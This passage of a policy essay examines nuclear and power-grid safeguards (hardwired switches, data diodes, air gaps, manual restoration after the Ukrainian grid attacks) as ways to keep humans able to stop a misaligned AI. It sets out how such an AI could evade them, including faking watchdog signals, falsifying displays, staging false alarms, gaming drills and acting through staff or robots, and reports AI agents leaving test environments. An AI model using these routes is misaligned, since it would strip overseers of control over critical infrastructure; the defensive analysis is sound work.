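The 5% figure is an illustration. Dorman told the commissioners that there was too little experience with digital systems to reliably estimate the probability of their common-cause failures. The staff preferred to assume such a failure would happen and then assess how well the plant would cope.

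### What the NRC relaxed, and what still holds

That way of calculating risk became the basis for loosening the policy. The 1993 version required a diverse backup if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function. The commissioners approved a revision in May 2023 (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). An applicant can now omit the backup by showing that other measures would prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure is not "risk significant".

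To show the latter, the applicant can assume that the digital system is certain to fail and calculate how much more often the reactor core would suffer damage. NRC guidance treats an increase of less than one in a million per year as not significant, if the increase in large early releases of radioactivity is also below one in 10 million per year. Reviewers must also consider safety margins and the plant's other layers of defense. A system could pass because the emergencies it responds to are rare, or because other equipment would handle them.

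The NRC's staff wanted to keep the requirement for manual controls unchanged. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked for risk calculations to apply to that requirement too. Dorman's paper rejected the idea because, without independent displays and controls, operators could not run the critical safety functions by hand after a digital failure. The commissioners approved a version that still requires independent manual controls in the main control room but lets an applicant propose an alternative if the plant's design is equally safe.

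This exception may be narrower in practice than it sounds, because the 2024 guidance calls for most alternatives to keep the controls independent of the digital system and to show that trained operators could use them reliably, wherever in the plant the controls are. The clearer gap is that the manual controls do not have to be hardwired. It dates from 1993, and Veil's memo confirms that it remains.

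The rule on failed automatic shutdown was still in force in August 2026. The NRC's proposed rule *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) treats the 2023 policy as current. It would also add to the regulations a duty to address common-cause failures in safety systems.

A much larger overhaul of NRC regulations, which President Trump ordered in May 2025, could change more. Domínguez, Camacho and Allen (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhaul*, expected the NRC to finish the new rules in November 2026. One package proposes 17 changes to reactor licensing, including, according to *Power Magazine*, more use of risk-based alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements. Anyone who wants to copy the nuclear rules for AI should therefore check which version they are copying. The 1993 staff proposal is closer to what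 a safeguard against hostile software would need than the policy that replaced it.

### Faults that plan

These rules are all written for unintentional faults. The NRC's 2024 guidance defines a common-cause failure as the result of a hidden design defect, which excludes deliberate attacks. A misaligned AI that had taken over a plant's computers would behave very differently from a bug.

In the example above, two digital channels and an operator failed together about 5 times in 10 million. If a hostile AI controls both channels, it can make them fail at any time, leaving only the operator, who fails 1 time in 100. The risk is then about 20,000 times higher, and adding a third or fourth digital channel would not lower it if the AI controlled those too.

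The NRC's method of assuming that the digital system fails is more realistic here than the beta-factor model, but it still treats the emergency as a chance event. When applicants analyze an action that a computer starts by mistake, they don't assume that another accident is under way at the same time. Hostile software could both cause the accident and disable the response to it.

It could also defeat safeguards that work well against ordinary faults. For example, the guidance mentions watchdog timers, which do not depend on the main software and put the equipment into a safe state. These timers typically act when a computer stops sending a regular signal, as it does when it crashes. A hostile computer can keep sending the signal and so prevent the timer from acting.

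If the operator's hardwired switch physically breaks the circuit that powers the magnets, no message from the computer can hold the rods up, however intelligent the AI that sends it. To block the switch, the AI would need a person or machine to tamper with the hardware, perhaps a robot that jams the breakers or a technician who rewires them in response to a forged work order. Staff could find such tampering by regularly throwing the switch and checking that the breakers open.

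The switch also has to keep the equipment off. Many large breakers have motors that can close them again on a remote command, so software could undo a shutdown unless the operator could lock the breaker open. The 2008 draft guide has a related requirement that once someone starts a protective action at a reactor, it should run to completion. A data center would need lockable breakers on every power supply, including its generators and batteries.

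Diversity is harder to preserve. NRC reviewers check that supposedly different parts of a safety system do not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. AI now writes a good deal of software, and if two suppliers used the same model to write the main controller and its backup, both programs could have the same blind spots, or the same deliberate flaw if the model was misaligned. A switch without software avoids this problem, but the instruments the operator relies on to decide when to use it may still have it.

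An older NRC text quoted by the National Academies accepts manual action from the control room if "time and information are available to the operators". A hostile AI could take away both. The NRC is already concerned about false information from ordinary faults. In one example from its guidance, an emergency cooling system starts only partly while the display shows success, which could take an operator longer to sort out than a complete failure to start. A hostile AI would have good reason to cause such confusion deliberately. A few gauges with their own sensors and wiring would make deception harder, if operators trusted them over the more detailed screens.

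The time allowance is also based on accidents. Designers normally give an operator 30 minutes to understand a problem and respond by hand, unless they can justify a different figure. That is reasonable when the physics of the reactor determines how fast the problem develops. A hostile AI could leave the operator much less time, or act so slowly that the operator would see nothing unusual in any single hour.

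Even with good instruments and plenty of time, somebody has to decide to turn the switch. Reactor operators have training, written procedures and measurable limits, and US law requires licensed operators to be on duty. If the pressure is too high and the rods have not dropped, they can shut the reactor down without first knowing why. No gauge measures whether an AI is misaligned, so a data center technician might see normal temperatures and power use while the AI inside was preparing to copy itself elsewhere.

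The AI could also deceive operators into stopping a protective action. The draft guide allows them to interrupt one after verifying that it started by mistake, and an AI that controlled the displays could supply convincing evidence of a mistake. It might cause several false alarms beforehand so that operators would mistake the real alarm for another false one. A data center's owner could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what would trigger a disconnection, such as the loss of independent monitoring, and by telling staff to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. Reactor operators can follow such a rule because a needless shutdown is usually safe, but a needless disconnection is not safe at every data center.

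## Keeping control systems off the network

A hardwired switch helps once hostile software is running a plant's equipment. Owners can also try to stop the software from taking control in the first place, by restricting or removing the links between the control system and the outside world. Engineers call the computers that run physical equipment operational technology, or OT, to distinguish them from office computers. An AI that cannot send commands to a plant's OT has to get a person to act for it, so isolation can create a human chokepoint even where machines do most of the work.

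### Firewalls, data diodes and air gaps

A firewall checks network traffic against a set of rules and blocks whatever the rules don't allow. The paper *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* describes the software behind those rules as both the firewall's greatest strength and its greatest weakness. The owner can change the rules in minutes to let a repair engineer connect, but an intruder who takes over the firewall can change them just as quickly.

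A data diode is a device that physically limits data to flowing in one direction. An air gap goes further by leaving the control system with no network connection to the outside.

| | Firewall | Data diode | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What blocks commands from outside | Software rules | Hardware with no return path | No connection at all |
| Can outsiders see live readings? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders send commands? | Yes, if the rules allow it or an intruder changes them | No | No |
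| How software updates usually arrive | Over the network | Someone carries them in | Someone carries them in |

The diode is the least familiar of these. A common design, which the manufacturer Waterfall Security sells to nuclear plants among others, works like this:

1. A computer inside the plant collects readings from the controllers, such as a turbine's temperature and speed.
2. A laser sends the readings down an optical fiber as pulses of light.
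3. A receiver at the other end turns the pulses back into data. It has a light detector but no laser, so it cannot send anything back.
4. A server outside the plant uses the data to keep an up-to-date copy of the plant's records, and engineers query the copy.

Computers on an ordinary network confirm what they receive. A diode cannot carry those confirmations back, so the sending software usually adds error-correcting data or sends readings more than once.

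An intruder who took over the outside server could falsify the copy and mislead anyone who relied on it, but could not open a valve. Any task that requires sending information into the plant needs somebody on site. An engineer at the turbine's manufacturer might see a worrying vibration within seconds, but would have to phone the plant and ask an operator to slow the machine. Staff also have to install new software, change settings and restart frozen controllers.

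The diode blocks helpful commands too. A government could not shut down an isolated plant remotely, so it would have to send someone or rely on the staff. A data center cannot put its AI servers behind an outward-only diode, because customers have to send requests in, but it could isolate the controls for its power and cooling so that the AI could read the building's temperature but not change it.

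### How nuclear plants and the grid apply this

American nuclear plants must follow a 2009 cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54. Owners must provide "high assurance" that cyberattacks will not disrupt the computers used for safety, security and emergency response, or the equipment that supports them. The NRC must also approve their cybersecurity plans. The rule's current text, in eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, does not mention diodes or air gaps.

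Those details are in Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes one way to comply that the NRC's staff will accept. Under the 2022 draft revision of *RG 5.71*, a plant sorts its systems into five levels, with safety and security systems in Level 4, the most protected. Data may flow only outwards, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, preferably through hardware that cannot carry anything back. A less protected system may start communicating with a more protected one only if the owner has justified the exception and analyzed its risk.

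In *Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (2021), the NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the commissioners to take a firmer line and require one-way hardware wherever a critical safety system sends data to a less important one. The committee argued against relying on security software because it protects only against attacks that someone has already seen, and because its constant updates could themselves carry malicious code into the plant. The committee was also concerned that the NRC's staff review cybersecurity late, when the owner may already have designed the network and might need a license amendment to change it.

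The staff had already rejected this recommendation in December 2020, saying that their review guidance could not impose a specific design. After the 2021 letter, they revised Regulatory Guide 5.71, partly because of the advisers' concerns, and published the new version in February 2023. According to Gavrilas (2023), in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, the staff had recommended the change to make designers more aware of the protections they could build in. A regulatory guide is not binding, so one-way hardware and hardwired switches both remain optional.

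Some designers are starting earlier anyway. The advisers noted that two recent reactor designs, NuScale and the APR-1400, already had one-way hardware. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) shows how to sort the systems of a new type of reactor into security zones during design.

The NRC has been stricter about which equipment the rule covers. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned it to narrow the rule, mainly to computers that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel, and the NRC refused in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. But the rule covers equipment only up to the plant's first connection to the outside power system.

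Beyond that point, the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) apply. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives one of them, CIP-005, as an example of a rule companies must consider when designing a network. CIP-005 requires grid companies to draw an electronic perimeter around their more important control systems, send outside traffic through controlled access points and block anything they have no reason to allow. Engineers may still log in remotely if they go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than one way. The grid rules therefore permit controlled two-way traffic, which the nuclear guide is meant to eliminate around the most critical systems.

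The difference is partly due to how reactors and grids operate. A reactor usually runs at a steady output with operators on site. A grid has thousands of unstaffed substations, and its control center may need to open a breaker or change a power station's output within seconds. If every substation had an outward-only diode, crews would have to drive out to throw the switches, as Ukrainian crews did after the 2015 cyberattack. This leaves a gap in the human chokepoint, because a misaligned AI might be unable to interfere with a reactor's safety systems but still take over the grid and control where the reactor's electricity goes.

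### Stuxnet and the limits of an air gap

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program, in 2010. It had sabotaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it.

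The plant's control system had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the software in. The security company Symantec traced the early infections to five organizations in Iran, which Kaspersky, another security company, later identified as industrial control firms. Contractors from such firms could have unknowingly brought the software in on a USB drive or a laptop. Someone may also have brought it in on purpose. In 2019, the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get an early version into the plant.

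Stuxnet proves that an air gap can fail, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. The attackers were probably two governments with spies, years to prepare and detailed knowledge of the equipment, and they still destroyed only a fraction of the centrifuges. Attacks that an air gap stopped would also be much less likely to become public. This evidence suggests that isolation makes an attack slower and more expensive, though a capable AI might reduce both the time and the cost.

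Defenders have concluded that isolated systems need as much protection as connected ones. The NRC tells plants to guard stand-alone computers just as carefully, and does not accept a data diode as sufficient protection by itself. Its draft guide lists four ways to bypass a diode: through suppliers, portable media, wireless links and people on site. An isolated system may also become connected by accident, because so many ordinary components now have built-in communications.

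An isolated plant needs USB drives more than a connected one does, so banning them would not solve the problem. Typical uses include updating a device's built-in software and collecting records for diagnosis elsewhere, according to NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025). NIST recommends that companies use only drives they own, keep them locked up, scan them before and after each use, and block unneeded ports, with glue if necessary.

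These precautions work better against a careless contractor than against a compromised supplier. Scanning finds malicious code that somebody has already identified. Checking a file's digital fingerprint shows that nobody altered it in transit, but not that it was harmless when it left the supplier. If the supplier's programmers used a misaligned AI to write the update, a technician could follow every rule and still carry malicious code into the plant.

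### Why plants are connecting anyway

Isolation is inconvenient, and control systems are increasingly being connected to networks. In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from several other countries published eight principles for connecting operational technology (OT) safely. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology* (2026), a notice from the US water industry's security network, describes the principles as a way to help owners who face growing business and regulatory pressure to connect. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian cybersecurity agency that worked on the principles, mentions remote access as one source of the new connections and warns that many OT systems were not designed with cybersecurity in mind. The last principle in NCSC's *Secure connectivity for operational technology* is to have a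 plan for isolating the system, which treats isolation as an emergency measure.

AI adds to the pressure to connect control systems because it needs data from the plant. The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. It recommends pushing data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back in, which a diode can enforce.

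One of their examples is a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails. The AI needs only to read sensor data and maintenance records, and people do the repairs, so keeping it isolated from the control system adds little work. Isolation adds much more when the AI is supposed to run the equipment. If an AI outside the plant recommended a new setting every five minutes, and an operator took one minute to check and enter each one, the job would take nearly five hours of every day. The owner would be tempted to connect the AI directly to the equipment. If the owner kept the operator instead, the operator might start entering the settings without checking them.

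The agencies do not rule out a direct connection, and their advice is not binding. They recommend that owners limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem could get worse before operators notice it. They are firmer about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies also recommend a way to fall back on manual control or traditional automation if the AI fails. Either would protect the plant against a faulty AI, but traditional automation would do less to keep humans indispensable, since the plant could still run with few people. Manual control would need staff who can do the work, and the agencies warn that relying on AI may erode their skills. They suggest training people to check the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses.

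Some of the new connections come with the equipment. According to CISA and its partners, certain OT devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to function. An owner could therefore lose an air gap by replacing an old controller. The agencies suggest that owners ask suppliers whether their products can work without a constant connection, and insist on a way to turn the AI features off.

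The diode does not protect the data that leaves the plant. The agencies warn that a central store of a plant's operating data could help attackers plan more precise damage, and that an AI model trained on the data may retain some of it. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant they attacked. A company that streams its readings to an AI for maintenance advice may be supplying similar knowledge, although the AI still could not use it in an attack without getting something or someone into the plant.

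### Acting through people

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered other companies' systems, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Keeping control systems off the network protects them from such agents more reliably than software rules, which the agents might find a way around. But the weak point then becomes the people with access to the isolated systems, including operators, repair crews and suppliers.

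Forcing an AI to work through staff is still an improvement in most cases. An AI that found a flaw in a popular firewall might enter hundreds of plants in an afternoon. Without network access, it would need somebody at each site, and any of them could become suspicious, refuse or be off sick. Suppliers are the exception, because one corrupted update could go to every customer, and the technicians who installed it would have no reason to object. Owners could limit the damage by installing updates at a few sites first and waiting, though an AI could design the code to stay dormant for longer than they waited.

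The people involved also need an independent way of knowing what they are doing. A technician who takes instructions from an AI through an earpiece, or follows a work order the AI wrote, in effect connects the AI to the control system, though more slowly than a network would. Whether an AI could also persuade staff to help it knowingly depends on how employers choose and supervise them.

Isolation protects against an AI outside the plant, so owners also have to keep capable AI out of the isolated network. If they installed one to run the equipment, the diode would stop outsiders from interfering with the AI, and only people at the site could turn it off.

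An air gap forces an AI to rely on people only because people are the ones who can walk up to a machine and plug something in. Robots could do this too. Meta and Microsoft are developing data center robots designed to handle cables. If a plant let in a robot controlled over the internet, an AI could hijack it and cross the air gap without human help.

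## Running a power grid by hand: Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

If hostile software gets into a control system, the owner may have to stop trusting the computers and run the equipment by hand. Ukrainian power companies did this after hackers caused blackouts in December 2015 and December 2016, and both times staff restored power within hours. But the companies had advantages that a more automated grid would lack, and the hackers behind the second blackout may have been counting on the manual restoration to cause more serious damage.

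### December 2015: driving to the substations

The first attack hit three regional electricity distributors: Prykarpattyaoblenergo, Kyivoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo. According to Booz Allen Hamilton's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), the hackers spent months inside the companies' office networks and stole passwords that let them into the control systems. On the afternoon of 23 December, operators saw cursors moving across their screens as the hackers opened breakers at one substation after another. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the operators could not log back in because the hackers had changed the passwords. About 225,000 customers lost power.

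The hackers also tried to keep the power off. They corrupted the devices that carry commands from the control room to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers. They wiped many of those computers, set backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded at least one call center with fake calls. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert based on interviews with staff at the companies, treats most of this as an attempt to interfere with restoring power. The US government has since attributed the attack to the Russian state.

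Despite the attack, workers could still close the breakers at the substations. Crews drove out, switched the equipment from automatic to manual, and closed them by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, an American cybersecurity training organization. Kyivoblenergo, which had lost supply to 80,000 customers, finished restoring power just before 7 p.m.

The investigators' reports give different counts of the substations the crews had to deal with. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American grid's center for sharing threat information (E-ISAC), gives a total of at least 27 for the three companies, which it describes as probably too low, but also lists 30 at Kyivoblenergo alone. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the number at over 50, which fits the other evidence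 better.

Restoring automation took far longer than restoring power. Idaho National Laboratory found that, more than two months later, the companies still had to switch the substation breakers by hand instead of remotely. This was partly because of the ruined devices and partly because the companies no longer trusted their networks.

Running a grid by hand for months takes many more people than a few hours of emergency switching. If a company had to keep one person at each of 50 substations day and night, covering the 168 hours in a week would take about five people per substation, allowing for holidays and sickness, or 250 in all. The Ukrainian companies may have managed with fewer by staffing only the most important substations, but a company that had cut its field staff to a few dozen could not have run its grid by hand for long.

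### December 2016: one large substation

The second attack hit Ukrenergo, the national company that runs the high-voltage grid. At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, equipment at its Pivnichna substation outside Kyiv went offline, and parts of the city and the surrounding region lost power. Pivnichna is a 330-kilovolt substation that feeds Kyiv's distribution network (C4ISRNET, *How a power grid got hacked*, 2017), so an outage there could affect far more people than one at an ordinary local substation.

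The city's power company lost 144.9 megawatts of load and the regional company lost 58, about 203 megawatts in total, according to Ukrenergo figures in UNIAN's *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named*. UNIAN's *Ukraine power cut was cyberattack* puts the loss at about a fifth of what Kyiv was using at that time of night.

In 2016 the hackers used a program, which researchers call Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, that could send commands directly to grid equipment, so nobody had to move a cursor. A person at a keyboard can open breakers only one at a time. A program could open them at many substations at once, although this attack hit just one substation.

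Ukrenergo's staff switched the equipment to manual and began restoring power after 30 minutes. According to a post by the company's head, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016), they finished within an hour and 15 minutes. C4ISRNET reports that they finished at 1:05 a.m., 72 minutes after the failure. Ukrenergo also moved all its other automated sites to local control until it knew what had happened. It could take this precaution because those sites could be run without central automation.

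### A trap for the people restoring power

A sophisticated program that caused only a one-hour blackout puzzled researchers for years. In 2019 the industrial security company Dragos proposed that the blackout was just the first step in a more ambitious attack. Its theory concerns protective relays, devices that measure the current in a line or transformer and open a breaker if the current becomes dangerous. Dragos had obtained Ukrenergo's network logs and used them to reconstruct the order of events, which Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, reports as follows:

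1. The hackers opened every breaker in the substation and cut the power.
2. About an hour later, they wiped the substation's computers, so that staff could no longer see the state of the equipment.
3. They then sent messages meant to put four protective relays into a mode for installing software, in which a relay protects nothing until someone restarts it.
4. They expected engineers to hurry to switch the power back on by hand, without knowing that the relays were off.

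An overload could then have destroyed a transformer or a power line and injured people working nearby. Dragos thinks the outage could have lasted weeks or months.

The plan failed, probably because the hackers made a mistake. They sent the messages to the wrong network addresses, so the relays never received them. Backup relays might also have prevented the damage. The staff's speed may have helped too. By Ukrenergo's account, they had been restoring power for half an hour by the time the hackers turned to the relays. But the timing isn't certain, because Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the Kyiv attack says the wiping happened just before midnight.

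Nobody outside the hackers' group knows what they intended. But the program contained a tool for disabling these relays, and using it after the power was off seems pointless unless they expected someone to turn it back on. Idaho National Laboratory also thinks the hackers were probably trying to make the system unsafe at the moment operators restored power by hand. It adds that Ukrenergo's willingness to do so, even without a full view of the system, gave them the opportunity.

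A hand-operated switch lets crews close a breaker, but they still need to know whether closing it is safe. Crews who expect sabotage would have to test the relays on site before restoring power. Suppose a crew needs 90 minutes to reach a substation and close its breakers. Each crew can restore four substations in six hours, so 13 crews can restore 50. If testing the relays adds another 90 minutes at each substation, the same crews need twelve hours. An attacker could also exploit this caution, because once crews know that relays can be sabotaged, a hint of tampering might be enough to slow them down everywhere.

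A misaligned AI could easily predict how a utility would restore power, because staff follow the procedures in their training manuals. Setting a trap for them by disabling relays would be much harder if the relays had no network connection. If the relays have to be networked, the utility could keep a few portable instruments that never connect to its network, so that crews could check a relay without relying on the computers that might have disabled it.

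### Why it worked, and where it might not

SANS and E-ISAC point out that the three Ukrainian companies hit in 2015 were attractive targets because they had automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely. But they had added this automation to equipment that people could still work by hand, and they still employed the people to do it. Several other things also helped them.

| | Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 | A more automated grid |
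|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Breakers had manual controls | Breakers may still have them, but batteries, wind farms and solar farms need software to run |
| Crews | Enough to reach dozens of substations in an afternoon | Fewer field staff, often covering more sites |
| Practice | Outages were common | Staff may never have run the system without computers |
| Size of the blackout | Small, with the rest of the grid still live | Possibly a whole region, with no live lines to reconnect to |
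| Conditions | Mild weather in 2015, and hospitals with their own generators | Possibly a cold spell, a storm or a war |

The small size of the blackout probably mattered most. When a Ukrainian crew closed a breaker, it reconnected customers to a running grid, where power stations were already balancing supply and demand. If the whole grid had gone down, staff would have had to start a few power stations without outside electricity, then connect customers in small blocks, balancing supply and demand as they went. The load lost in 2016 was a tiny fraction of what Texas cut in its 2021 emergency. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect of even the 2015 attack as low for the power system as a whole, though serious for the companies.

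The role of practice is harder to establish because nobody measured it. Companies that had lived through years of rationing in the 1990s, and whose customers were used to power cuts, were probably better at restoring power than companies that rarely lose it. SANS warned soon after the attack that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems in the same way.

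Some jobs on a grid are too fast for people. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that automatic systems have to handle balancing within milliseconds, while a person should approve decisions about restoring service. A utility that gave the fast work to AI could not hand it back to a human operator in an emergency. It would need simpler automatic equipment to take over, with people deciding what to reconnect and when. This is a limited drawback, because protective relays did that kind of work long before anyone considered using AI for it.

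Manual restoration also gives people some power over AI. A crew that closes breakers by hand decides who gets electricity back, and it could leave a data center disconnected while restoring power to a nearby hospital. If the data center has its own generators, this would matter only once they ran out of fuel.

### Later attacks

Hackers have kept attacking power systems, sometimes when manual restoration would be much harder. In late 2022, the Russian-linked group Sandworm probably tripped the breakers at a substation in Ukraine during a wave of missile strikes on the country's infrastructure, according to Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) of the security company Mandiant. Crews who can normally drive to a substation may be unable to reach it under bombardment, or may be busy repairing physical damage elsewhere. An AI could similarly prolong a blackout by waiting for a storm before it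 attacked.

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to the group behind the two Ukrainian blackouts. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* describes it as the first major coordinated attack on many small energy sites.

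No one lost power, though the hackers damaged some equipment beyond repair. Grid operators could not monitor or control the wind and solar farms, but as The Record explains, losing communications does not by itself shut down power equipment. Losing control of the farms is tolerable while they supply a modest share of the power. If they supplied most of it, operators who could not turn them down on a windy night might struggle to keep the grid stable, and would have to send someone to each site.

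In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed that the hackers had also attacked a second heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. Its steam turbine shut down. The hackers had reached the plant from a wind farm through a private mobile data network. According to CERT Polska (2026), investigators had not seen this route before and needed more than three months to work out what had happened. An owner who believed only public internet connections were dangerous would not have thought to cut this one.

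The Polish case suggests that falling back to manual control will become harder as grids draw more power from small, unstaffed sites. Ukraine's crews had to visit dozens of substations. With thousands of small sites, crews would have far more places to visit, and usually nobody living nearby would know the equipment. But an attacker would also have to disable many more sites to cause a large blackout, unless the sites share the same control software, as those with equipment from one manufacturer often do.

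### The American response

U.S. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016, arguing that the blackout caused by the 2015 attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not still relied on manual technology. Congress passed the act in December 2019 as part of the annual defense policy law.

The Act set up a voluntary two-year pilot program for energy companies at the national laboratories. Researchers would look for weaknesses in the companies' most critical control systems and study ways to isolate and defend those systems, including analog and other non-digital controls, single-purpose systems, and physical controls. A working group of government and industry experts would then help develop a national strategy.

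The Department of Energy's *National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy*, published in June 2022, is much broader than the original idea. Its main aim is to get engineers to think about cyberattacks when they design equipment, so that a hacked controller cannot do serious physical harm. Manual operation is only one way to do this. An engineer might instead fit a mechanical valve that releases pressure whatever the software does, which protects the plant without requiring anyone to know how to run it by hand.

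The strategy also doesn't require a utility to keep its manual switches, and the Act gave federal agencies no new power to issue regulations. A utility can replace a hand-operated breaker with one that works only through software without breaking this law, though it may be ignoring good advice. The nuclear guidance on hardwired controls also recommends more than it requires.

### What supervising automation does to skill

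Manual switches are of little use if nobody remembers how to use them. A person who supervises reliable automation gets little practice at doing the work and has few reasons to pay attention. Psychologists have studied this mostly in aviation, and doctors have recently begun to study it in medicine. Nobody appears to have measured it in grid operators who work with AI, so the evidence has to come from aviation and medicine.

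In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught about a third of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, in which watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers caught nearly all the faults it missed. This suggests that people stop checking a system that behaves consistently when they have other work to do, and control room operators usually have other work.

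An operator who notices a failure must then be able to take over. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this ability in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removing parts of the automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft, even though many said they rarely practiced. They had much more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route, and recognizing a failed instrument.

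If the same is true of power grids, a lineworker who has not closed a breaker by hand for years could probably still do it. A dispatcher equally out of practice would be more likely to misjudge which breaker to close next, or whether the line behind it can carry the load. Utilities that want to be able to fall back on manual operation should therefore worry at least as much about their control room staff as about their field crews.

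The most relevant study of AI comes from Polish hospitals. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of about a fifth.

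The study was not randomized, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, so the doctors may have become less attentive without AI rather than less skilled. A power company would need to retrain dispatchers who had lost the skill, but those who had only lost the habit of concentrating might recover within a shift or two, which may still be too long during a blackout.

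### Proving that people can still take over

Under one proposal, an owner could let AI run a plant only after proving that people can run it without AI. Staff would have to operate the plant safely with the AI switched off for a set time, such as 72 hours, and repeat the exercise regularly. A claim in a manual that people can take over would not count as proof.

Such a rule would need to list the events that trigger a switch to manual control, such as bad sensor data or suspected tampering, and give operators the authority to switch without first calling the AI team. The owner would also set a time limit for staff to stabilize the plant, perhaps 30 minutes, and measure whether they meet it. After a real failure, the AI would return at first only as an adviser, so that operators could compare its suggestions with their own decisions before giving it back control.

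This rule would be easiest to introduce soon. In most industrial plants AI still only advises, and older control and safety systems remain in place underneath it, but companies have started to let it control equipment. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI control part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators who worked at a plant before it used AI still remember how to run it without AI. Once most of them have retired, the first drill might show that the plant can no longer operate without AI, and the owner would then have a strong reason to ask for an exemption.

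A 72-hour test would cover the emergency phase of an attack like the one in 2015, but not the two months of manual work that followed. Staff can get through three days on overtime and canceled leave, so an owner could pass the test without employing enough people to keep going into a fourth week. A stricter rule would make the owner show a staffing plan for several months, which would cost more and require keeping more trained people than the plant needs day to day.

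Drills can also be too easy. An owner will naturally choose a calm day, warn everyone beforehand and start with the plant running smoothly. A misaligned AI could deliberately make drills easy too, by handing over the plant in a stable condition every time so that managers come to see the switch to manual control as routine. It could then hand over the plant in the worst possible condition when people needed to take over for real. Inspectors could counter this by choosing when drills happen and starting some of them in a simulator with the plant already in trouble.

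The alert that CISA published after the 2015 attack advises companies to practice running or safely shutting down their equipment on the assumption that the control system is actively working against them. Most drills don't go this far. In such a drill, some screens would show false readings and some relays would be secretly disabled, as the hackers apparently intended at Pivnichna. A crew would fail if it restored power without checking the relays, even if it did so within an hour.

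## Laws that require licensed operators on duty

A company can only run drills with a crew it still employs. In most industries, companies may cut staff as machines take over, but American nuclear plants are legally required to keep a minimum number of qualified people on duty. Few existing laws come closer to reserving work for humans. However, the NRC wrote this rule to keep reactors safe, and is now relaxing it for new designs that it expects to be safe with fewer people.

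### Who has to be in a reactor control room

Section 50.54(m) of the NRC's regulations sets how many licensed operators and senior operators a plant needs on each shift. Operators may work the reactor's controls, and senior operators may also direct the operators. The rule took effect on 1 January 1984, according to the NRC's *Task HF1*, a record of the agency's work on shift staffing. A plant with one running reactor needs two operators and two senior operators, or four people in all. A plant with two running reactors needs five people if the reactors share a control room and seven if each has its own.

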